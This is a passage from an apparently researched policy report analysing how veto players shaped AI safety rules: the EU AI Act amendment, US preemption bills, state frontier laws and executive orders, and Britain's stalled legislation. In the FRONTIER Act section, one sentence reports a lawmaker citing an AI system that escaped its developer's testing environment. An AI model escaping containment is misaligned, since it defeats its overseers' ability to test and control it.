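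In November 2023, with the talks nearly over, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The other governments could have outvoted them, but had good reason not to override three of the EU's largest members. Under the final compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Only developers of the most capable models have the heavier duties on serious risks and incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

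These heavier duties are the part of the Act that counts as an AI safety rule in this report, and the slow procedure helped produce them. If the EU had needed only one veto player's agreement and had passed the Commission's text in 2021, the law would have barely covered general-purpose models.

The same round of talks in December 2023 settled a dispute over facial recognition. Parliament wanted to ban its live use in public places, while governments wanted to let the police use it. They agreed on a ban with exceptions, such as searching for kidnapping victims. Nobody has shown that one side gave ground on policing in return for a concession on AI models, but the negotiators settled both issues within three days.

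Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, describes smaller bargains from her time negotiating for Parliament. Developers could declare that a system in a high-risk field was not high-risk if it did only minor tasks, but they had to list it in an EU database. The Commission wanted a separate legal basis for companies to process sensitive personal data when checking for bias, and Parliament resisted until the last weeks of drafting in January 2024. Governments did not want a specific duty to provide training about AI. All three issues were reopened less than two years later.

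The Act's duties also started in stages, which let companies and governments put off most of the cost. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys, a year later.

### Reopening the law

The pressure to loosen the Act began outside AI policy. In November 2024, three months after the Act entered into force, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" to cut the burden of rules on business. The Commission has since proposed ten packages of amendments on subjects including farming, chemicals and defense, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The November 2025 package included the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, and a separate proposal on data and privacy.

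The Commission had two main reasons for wanting to postpone the high-risk duties. The technical standards that would tell companies in detail how to comply were late, and many governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Caroli thinks the missing authorities were the more serious problem, because the law can't work without enforcers, whereas the standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways. If she is right, the governments that voted for the delay had helped to make it necessary.

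The Commission did not get everything it proposed. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows the Commission's text beside Parliament's changes.

| Issue | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Final amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When standards are ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Fixed dates: December 2027 and August 2028 | Parliament's dates |
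| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it | Companies must support it, but need not reach a set level |
| Listing systems that developers declare not high-risk | No longer required | Required, with less detail | Required, with less detail |
| Deadline for existing AI generators to mark their output | February 2027 | November 2026 | December 2026 |
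| Nudification apps | No ban | Ban | Ban from December 2026 |

Parliament did, however, want lighter duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. The talks broke down over this question after 12 hours on the night of 28 April, as Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. By then, the three institutions had already agreed on the new dates, according to Conventus Law, a legal publisher.

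They settled the product question eight days later. AI in machinery now falls mainly under the machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements. For other products, the Commission can switch off particular duties where another law gives the same protection.

### Why the amendment passed so quickly

Unlike most permanent laws, the AI Act contained duties that did not yet apply. If the players failed to agree, most of the high-risk duties would start on 2 August 2026, before the standards were ready. For nearly everyone involved, this reversion point was worse than both the situation at the time and the proposed delay.

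The situation resembles the upward drift in the three-party example, because the missing standards had made the Act more expensive to comply with than lawmakers had expected.

The deadline also explains how the institutions could fail to agree on products in April and succeed in May. Suppose each side valued the delay at 10 and its preferred answer on products at 3. Neither would give up the delay to win on products, but each could hold out for a while, hoping the other would give in first. By May they had little time left to hold out. The remaining formalities took 81 days. At that pace, a deal after 13 May would have missed the deadline, although the institutions might have moved faster.

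The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on the third day after publication "as a matter of urgency", six days before the duties were due to start. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day, which would have been 13 August, after that start date.

The data proposal offers a comparison because the Commission presented it in the same package and the same institutions had to approve it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that the institutions dealt with the AI changes separately because of the August deadline. Governments agreed on their position on AI in four months, but they took eleven months to agree on data, reaching a position on 21 October 2026, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). This fits the explanation that the deadline sped up agreement, but the proposals also differ in content. The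 data proposal would weaken privacy law and let companies train AI on personal data, which would have divided governments whatever the deadline.

### What each institution wanted

The most direct support for the deadline explanation is the Council's statement that the negotiators gave the dates "utmost priority" because the high-risk rules were due to apply in August.

The Commission's behavior is harder to interpret. Caroli pointed out that it could have proposed only a delay, which might have passed in a couple of months. The EU had done this in spring 2025, when it postponed its sustainability reporting rules in under two months and left the more divisive changes for later. For the AI Act, the Commission combined the delay and the other changes in one bill. Caroli warned that this put pressure on Parliament and the Council, because if they rejected or delayed the bill, the original rules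 would apply in August.

Like the Oregon school officials, the Commission could gain from an unattractive reversion point. But unlike Oregon's voters, Parliament and the Council could rewrite the proposal, and they rejected several parts of it. The Commission did better on sensitive data. The amendment treats the bias provision as a legal basis and extends it to developers and users of all kinds of AI. This goes beyond what Parliament resisted in 2024, although Parliament limited the provision to cases of strict necessity.

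In Parliament, the votes of the center and left fit the explanation better than those of the right. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the final vote by political group.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (center-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
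| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (right-wing) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |

The Socialists, Greens and liberals objected strongly to leaked drafts of the proposal in November 2025, but most of their members voted for the result. The deadline probably helped to persuade them, and presumably so did the nudification ban and the duties that Parliament had restored, so we cannot tell from the vote how much the deadline alone mattered.

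The Conservatives complained that the amendment did too little for small companies. A party that wants looser rules should still prefer a delay to no delay, so the models predict a yes vote. But the amendment would have passed even if every abstainer had voted against it, so the Conservatives could show their dissatisfaction without risking the delay. In March, 569 members had voted for Parliament's own version.

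Political groups can also hide national divisions. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained, including most of the French liberals and Socialists.

### Loosening without new evidence about risk

The amendment counts against the simple idea that a system with many veto players will be stuck with its early AI rules. It is consistent with veto-player theory, though, because all three institutions wanted the delay. A harder test would be a case where new evidence convinced two of the institutions but not the third.

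The amendment is also weak evidence that the EU revises its rules when it learns more about risk. Its stated reasons for the delay are late standards, late authorities and higher costs. They do not include any finding that hiring software or AI in medical devices has turned out to be safer than legislators thought. Experience with the high-risk duties could not have shown this, because they had never applied. The Commission did no impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical and left no real options to compare. Caroli disputes this because several of the changes reopened political compromises, but she accepts that there was neither the time nor the data for a proper assessment.

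By December 2027 the delay may show the EU whether companies can work with the new standards, but it will produce little evidence about risk or about whether the duties prevent harm.

The nudification ban is the exception. In early 2026, people used the chatbot Grok to make millions of sexual images of others without their consent within a few days, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Koever, 2026). Parliament backed a ban in March, and it was law by July. The amendment cites the spread of such tools since the Act's adoption as the reason. The ban was a quick response to new evidence, but it had unusual advantages. The victims were easy to identify, hardly anyone defended the apps, and a bill to amend the Act was already before Parliament. Without that bill, supporters would have had to persuade the Commission to propose one.

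Evidence about the dangers of frontier models is likely to be more ambiguous, and the amendment hardly changed the rules for them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The main change to these rules was procedural, as the Commission no longer needs a formal legal act to approve a code of practice. The amendment is therefore weak evidence of how easily the EU could revise its frontier rules. France, Germany and Italy had doubts about binding duties for these models in 2023, and an attempt to tighten the duties might revive the dispute.

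The amendment rolled back almost nothing already in force. One exception is the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025. Companies now only have to support such learning. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, omits this exception and states that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

### Did the EU fix anything?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment moved the deadlines but left the Act's real faults alone. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as health care and policing, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Too few organizations are qualified to check products under several EU laws at once, and small companies may still not know which checks they need. She welcomes the nudification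 ban because legislators found a specific problem and fixed it, and regrets that they didn't do the same for the rest of the Act.

Raposo also criticizes the computing threshold for general-purpose models because only a few frontier developers can confidently tell whether a model crosses it. This objection seems weaker, since those are mostly the companies the threshold is meant to cover.

The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), which predates Raposo's essay, defends the delay by arguing that the new dates will help to ensure that standards and other tools are in place before the rules apply. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidance for makers of regulated products by August 2027, and lets organizations that check products apply once for approval under several laws. Raposo accepts that some of these measures could help but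 doubts that there are enough qualified organizations to make them work.

Other critics think the EU should not have reopened the law. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the Commission should have spent the time on guidance, enforcement and finishing the standards. The European consumer organization BEUC objects that the Commission can now exempt more products from parts of the Act without a new law. Raposo wants a thorough redesign, but like AlgorithmWatch thinks the Commission should have dealt with the causes of the delay.

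Whether the delay was worthwhile will depend largely on the standards. If they are late again, the veto players will face the same default in December 2027 and have the same reason to postpone. Caroli pointed out that the Commission's original plan, which tied the start date to the standards, would have rewarded companies for slowing them down. Fixed dates reduce that incentive, but companies that expect another postponement would still have it.

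## Case history: Congress and the US states

Congress has never passed an AI safety rule, so it has had none to postpone or amend. Its main fights over AI in 2025 and 2026 were about preemption, which means using federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Supporters say companies can't work under fifty different sets of rules. Opponents reply that the states have acted and Congress hasn't.

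| Proposal | Length of preemption | State laws affected | Federal safety duties in return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | 10 years | Nearly all AI rules | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | 5 years | AI rules, with exceptions for child safety and artists | None | Blackburn withdrew |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | No agreed text | No agreed text | None | Republicans dropped it |
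| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws on developing AI models | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanent | Frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar, plus emergency orders | In committee, under revision |

### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House passed President Donald Trump's tax and budget bill by one vote. A clause in the bill would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. According to a critical memo published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the clause covered nearly everything a modern computer can do, and its apparent exceptions would not protect any state law.

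Republicans chose a budget bill because it cannot be filibustered, but that route has its own veto point. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether each provision is really about money. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal funding. According to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025), he first proposed denying states that regulated AI access to a $42 billion broadband fund.

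The Texas Tribune (2025) listed four Republican senators among the ban's most ardent opponents: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Republicans held 53 seats, so if everyone else voted with their party, these four and the 47 Democrats could remove the clause by 51 to 49. Three defectors would only tie the vote, and a tied amendment fails.

Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the ban to five years and to let states regulate children's online safety and the use of artists' voices and images. Blackburn then backed out and joined the Democrats' amendment, as Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She said that Congress should not block state protections before it had passed its own.

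The Senate's opposition to preemption was weaker than the 99–1 vote that followed suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, nobody gained anything by defending the clause, so even Cruz voted to remove it. A scale of senators' positions based on this vote would wrongly place him beside Hawley.

### The defense bill

Within months, Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce returned to the idea of pausing state AI rules. S&P Global (2025) reported that the pause could be added to the annual defense bill. It also cited a trade group's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. The group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represents companies that the pause would have freed from those rules.

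Attaching an unpopular clause to a defense bill can help it pass, because few members want to vote against military pay. Like the Oregon school officials, the clause's supporters could hope that those voting would accept it to avoid a worse reversion point. But the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it could not pass without seven Democrats. In a November letter, the Office of Sen. Markey (2025) urged Senate Democrats to oppose the whole bill.

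State officials of both parties also objected. *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025) quotes James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, as saying that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice".

Republican leaders left the clause out, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes. They did so before any vote, so it is unclear whether a Democratic filibuster or Republican defections would have killed it. Trump then turned to an executive order, which could not displace state laws by itself.

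In March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that Congress preempt state laws on AI development without creating a new regulator. The framework had no legal force, so opponents did not need to block it. A bill based on it would still have needed the votes of seven Democratic senators, and the framework included few new duties for AI developers that might have attracted those votes.

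### Why ten years became three

The next attempt had a Democratic co-author from the start. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

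The draft also required audits and continuing assessments by licensed private organizations. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that no federal agency could veto a model's release under the draft.

In return, the draft would preempt state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using them. The preemption would expire after three years. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the expiry date would force Congress to "remain engaged" as technology and case law change.

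Bargaining explains the shorter limit at least as well. The limit was cut from ten years to five to win Blackburn's vote. By 2026 the sponsors needed Democrats, many of whom saw the state laws as the only protection available. Such legislators give up less under a temporary preemption, which is the same reason the skeptics in the two-party example accept a rule that expires. No public document explains why the sponsors chose three years rather than two or four.

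The preemption of state rules would expire after three years, but the federal duties would stay. Companies would then face both the federal rules and any state rules still on the books, so the companies rather than the safety groups would have to persuade Congress to act.

The time limit did not win over the critics. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written and wanted narrower preemption and stronger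 federal powers.

### A permanent preemption on fewer subjects

The sponsors made both changes in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. The bill keeps the safety duties from the June draft. It would preempt state law on only three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their power over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far, backed the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

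The section on state laws in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the earlier three-year limit and has no expiry date. The sponsors had apparently accepted a narrower scope in exchange for removing the limit, and at least one important critic preferred the result. This counts against the view that sunset clauses make agreement easier. Three years is a long time in AI, and a group worried about what states can regulate may care more about which subjects the section covers than about when it expires.

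The bill does put expiry dates on the government's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The duties themselves would depend on a developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

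| Developer | Who is covered | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and on critical incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Published safety plan and yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed organization |

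The clause on state laws forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. According to the sponsors' summary, this is aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but a court might have to decide whether a law already in force imposes anything new. The clause also seems to allow other kinds of safety rules. A state could perhaps still require developers to be able to shut a model down, which was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047.

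Incidents can persuade reluctant veto players, and those during the summer made some Republicans keener on regulation. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the FRONTIER Act by citing an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

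In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block a model's release, and preempt state laws. Fifteen months earlier, Cruz had sponsored the ten-year ban, which included no federal duties.

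By then, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, insiders saw the Senate bill as the only one with a chance before 2027. But disagreements with Anthropic put the senators' agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk, a financial news service. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions. The company was an influential lobbyist rather than a veto player because it had no vote.

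### After the midterms

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it there in September. Trahan issued a summary of an updated version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, with the text to follow. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends in January, so she was presumably preparing for the next Congress.

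That Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. The veto players are the same three institutions, but each party needs a very different number of votes from the other.

| Votes needed in the Senate | 2025–2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans needed to end a filibuster of a bill that all Democrats support | 13 | 4 |
| Republicans needed to override a veto of that bill | 20 | 11 |
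| Democrats needed to end a filibuster of a bill that all Republicans support | 7 | 16 |

Under the last row, preemption without safety duties probably cannot pass. Republicans also lose the budget route, which requires a majority in both chambers, and Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor.

For a safety bill, the main obstacle shifts from the Senate to the president. Four Republican votes look attainable because Hawley and Blackburn have already broken with their party on AI, although opposing a federal ban on state laws is different from supporting a federal law. Trump's signature is harder to predict. He strongly opposed state safety laws such as New York's in late 2025, but in June 2026 he ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. If he is less willing to accept a bill than the fourth Republican senator, the filibuster is redundant under the absorption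 rule, and abolishing it would not help Democrats pass an AI law while he is president.

The two chambers may also want different things from a Democratic majority. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI, and Casar has called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). Trump would be unlikely to sign a bill written to satisfy them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

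### How governors changed the state laws

While Congress argued, Democrats passed frontier AI laws in three states they fully controlled. In each state, the governor could veto a bill passed by his or her own party.

| State | What the legislature first passed | What the governor did | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (2024): shutdown ability, safety plans, yearly audits | Vetoed it | SB 53 (2025): published safety plans and incident reports, no audits |
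| New York | RAISE Act (2025): fines up to $30 million, no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Signed it after legislative leaders agreed to changes | Fines from $1 million, no ban on release |
| Illinois | SB 315 (2026): safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits from 2028 | Signed it | The same |

Overriding Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 would have taken 54 votes in the California Assembly, where the bill had fewer than 50. The legislature had not overridden any governor since 1979. In practice, legislators had to write a bill he would sign.

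Newsom's veto message was an unreliable guide to what he would sign. He complained that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to developers of the largest models. But SB 53 imposes a lighter burden, with no shutdown requirement or audits, and its duties mostly concern what companies must write down, publish and report. An expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended much of this approach, which may also have made him readier to sign the bill.

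In the three-party model, nobody ever vetoes a bill, because the agenda setter knows exactly what the others will accept. Real vetoes happen partly because drafters have to guess what the others will accept. Charles Cameron argued in *Veto Bargaining* (2000) that presidents also veto bills to get better offers, since Congress often sends back a revised version. SB 1047 and SB 53 fit that pattern well, and the bargaining caused a one-year delay.

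Governor Kathy Hochul of New York won changes to the RAISE Act without vetoing it, so a count of vetoes would miss her influence. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and she did not sign it for six months. New York governors often use this period to negotiate changes, which legislative leaders promise to pass the following year. Hochul signed the act in December on those terms. The new version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, but it kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is far shorter than California's.

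In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker could also have returned SB 315 with specific changes, which the legislature could have accepted by simple majority. His veto was weaker on paper, since an override in Illinois takes three-fifths of each chamber and Democrats held more seats than that. He signed the bill in July 2026, and Illinois adopted the audits that Newsom had helped to keep out of California's law.

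By then the largest developers were already writing safety plans for California, so Illinois's requirements were less of a change for them. California's weaker law may have made Illinois's stronger one easier to pass. In the three-party model, a weak first law limits which laws can follow, but only within the same legislature.

### Colorado's rule that never took effect

Colorado's AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it is not a safety rule in the sense used here. It is still the clearest American example of a state revising an early AI law. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature throughout.

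Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act in May 2024 with a letter listing his reservations and asking legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They tried in the spring of 2025 but failed to agree. In August, at a special session called mainly to fix the budget, they postponed the start to June 2026 without resolving the dispute over its substance. In 2026, before the act took effect, they repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one due to take effect in 2027, according to AI CERTs, a training company.

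Polis could not have loosened the law alone, and his party's legislators could have let it start on schedule. They may have chosen not to partly because nobody had yet benefited from the law, so it lacked the organized defenders that protect older federal programs, while the companies that would have had to comply were already organized.

The delayed start had also made the act easier to pass. A governor with doubts could sign in 2024 knowing that he would have nearly two years to reopen it. The models predict that a reluctant veto player will behave this way when a rule will be easy to undo, and the EU treated its high-risk duties similarly. In both places the first agreement was to postpone, because everyone who wanted changes could support more time even if they disagreed about the changes.

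Democrats repealed the act about two years after passing it, while they still held both chambers, although Ragusa's results would suggest that it was fairly safe from repeal under those conditions. Their majorities protected it from Republicans but not from a governor who had disliked it from the start. If the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are similarly vulnerable, this will probably become clear when each state's next governor takes office, although those laws impose lighter requirements on far fewer companies.

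### Fifty places to adopt and one to preempt

Federalism gives supporters of a rule many chances to pass it. If Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes a bill requiring audits, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois may sign one. One state can also affect the whole country, because a developer that writes a safety plan for California has little reason to withhold it in Texas.

The Senate filibuster, with its 60-vote threshold, makes a federal AI safety rule hard to pass, but it also protects state laws by making it hard for Congress to preempt them. In 2025 it forced supporters of the ten-year ban to use the budget process, where four Republicans were enough to stop them.

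State laws also change what companies will accept from Congress. Suppose the business party wants a strictness of 2 and the safety party wants 9. If no state has a rule, the business party will accept a federal law no stricter than 4. Now suppose that state laws together amount to a strictness of 5. If strictness were the only issue, the parties could not agree on a federal law, because any change would make one of them worse off. But companies would rather follow one set of rules than several. If the business party would tolerate two extra points of strictness to get a single standard, it would accept a federal law as strict as 7.

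The central trade in the FRONTIER Act would give the safety party two points but take away the states' freedom to go further. State laws created the demand for this trade. The ten-year ban offered the safety party nothing in return, which is probably the main reason it failed.

If such a deal permanently preempts state rules and the federal rules turn out to be too weak, the fifty state legislatures can no longer make up for them on the preempted subjects, and 41 senators can stop Congress from fixing them. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk in two ways. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties even if the administration was lax, and a new under secretary at the Commerce Department could set minimum requirements for safety plans without a new law. But according to the bill's summary, that official could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so Congress would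 have to act to cover a dangerous model that needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

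## Case history: rules that one actor can make or undo

An American president can issue an executive order without asking Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. The Chinese leadership and a British government with a majority in the House of Commons also face few formal vetoes. If vetoes are what slows AI rules down, all three should be able to adopt and drop these rules quickly.

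### An order that lasted less than 15 months

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on October 30, 2023 that covered AI issues from immigration to housing and included an AI safety rule in the sense used here. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. A president can't create powers that no statute grants, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* counts the reporting duty as binding and therefore groups the order with the EU AI Act rather than with voluntary guidelines.

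Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it six months earlier, so new evidence about AI risk probably had little to do with the decision. Three days later, Trump told officials to find anything done under the old order that conflicted with his own policy, and to suspend or undo it.

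| What the 2023 order produced | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | Ended at once; a draft regulation requiring quarterly reports never took effect |
| Unfinished tasks for federal agencies | Ended at once |
| The US AI Safety Institute, which tests models | Kept, under a new name and with a new mission |
| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | Kept |
| The threshold of 10²⁶ operations | California used it in SB 53, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act copied it |

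The new administration kept the institute and the AI officers because it had a use for them. The threshold survived in California because the president has no authority over state law.

A federal statute would have been harder to repeal, because that would have needed 60 senators and Republicans had 53. But veto players who can block a law's repeal may still be unable to get it enforced. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, he also told the Justice Department not to enforce a 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, even though Congress had passed it with large majorities in both parties. He extended the pause several times. A president who disliked a reporting law could likewise have ignored the reports.

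### Trump's return to reviewing models

Trump changed course in his second year. On June 2, 2026, he asked companies by executive order to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies can decline, and the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials have since finalized the arrangements, CBS News reports in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

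Federal policy on frontier models thus went from compulsory reports to none to voluntary previews in 32 months, while Congress passed nothing. Nobody outside the White House had to approve these changes, so they reflect fairly directly what the two presidents wanted. Both ended up wanting officials to see powerful models early, but only Biden was willing to require companies to cooperate.

### Britain's missing law

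Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. Its manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and by convention the House of Lords does not block a government's manifesto promises. Few AI laws have had an easier path, but 29 months after the election the government has not introduced a bill.

The same sentence of the manifesto promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create such images of adults without their consent, so the government was evidently able to pass an AI law when it wanted to.

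Ministers have neither committed to legislation nor ruled it out. In September 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister, a government spokesperson warned against assuming that existing law would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan then said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centers to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought this overstated the law, since developers who copy material without a license risk a lawsuit but probably not prosecution. The constraints Narayan cited also do not restrict models trained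 abroad, which are the ones British people mostly use. Within days, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

On December 6, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds gave the clearest reason for not legislating. He rejected a legal duty to let independent experts test models before release because companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Officials also fear that if there were a new regulator, the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, could lose its early access to American models, which depends on goodwill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent weeks working with the companies and the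 US government to keep that access.

Companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the US, according to Centre for the Governance of AI research cited in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith 2026). The EU has binding rules for frontier models and Britain doesn't, so such rules might add roughly four percentage points, though the EU's other technology laws may account for some of the gap. That would be a drawback, but far short of the threatened loss of access. However, companies would give up less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU, and the figures don't cover the institute's early access. A single country can pass such a law, as South Korea has done. Its law has been in force since January 2026, although the government promised to hold off on fines for at least a year.

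American AI companies' power to withhold models leads the British government to prefer weaker rules. The companies are not hidden veto players, because Parliament could pass the law at any time without their agreement.

A revolt by Labour's own members does not explain the delay either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports or stop a release. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour, and its Labour chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. But the committee can only recommend, whereas the European Parliament had the veto it needed to get duties for general-purpose models into the AI Act.

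Britain may still get some binding powers soon by another route. On October 12, Narayan said the government was considering AI additions to a cybersecurity bill already in the House of Lords. The government tabled an amendment on October 19, with detailed regulations to follow later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith's article describes a clause that would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, if essential services such as energy companies rely on those models. Smith complains that legislators would have only one real chance to examine the clause. One would expect both this speed, a week from idea to draft legal text, and the thin scrutiny with a single veto player.

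The bill had not passed by November 30, when the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In it, Burnham called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how they manage risks, neither of which British law requires. If he is worried that Britain would lose access to models by acting alone, calling for an international agreement is consistent, because companies can't withhold their models from every country at once. But this approach also makes a British rule depend on many foreign governments, each of which can refuse.

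### China's quick rule and missing law

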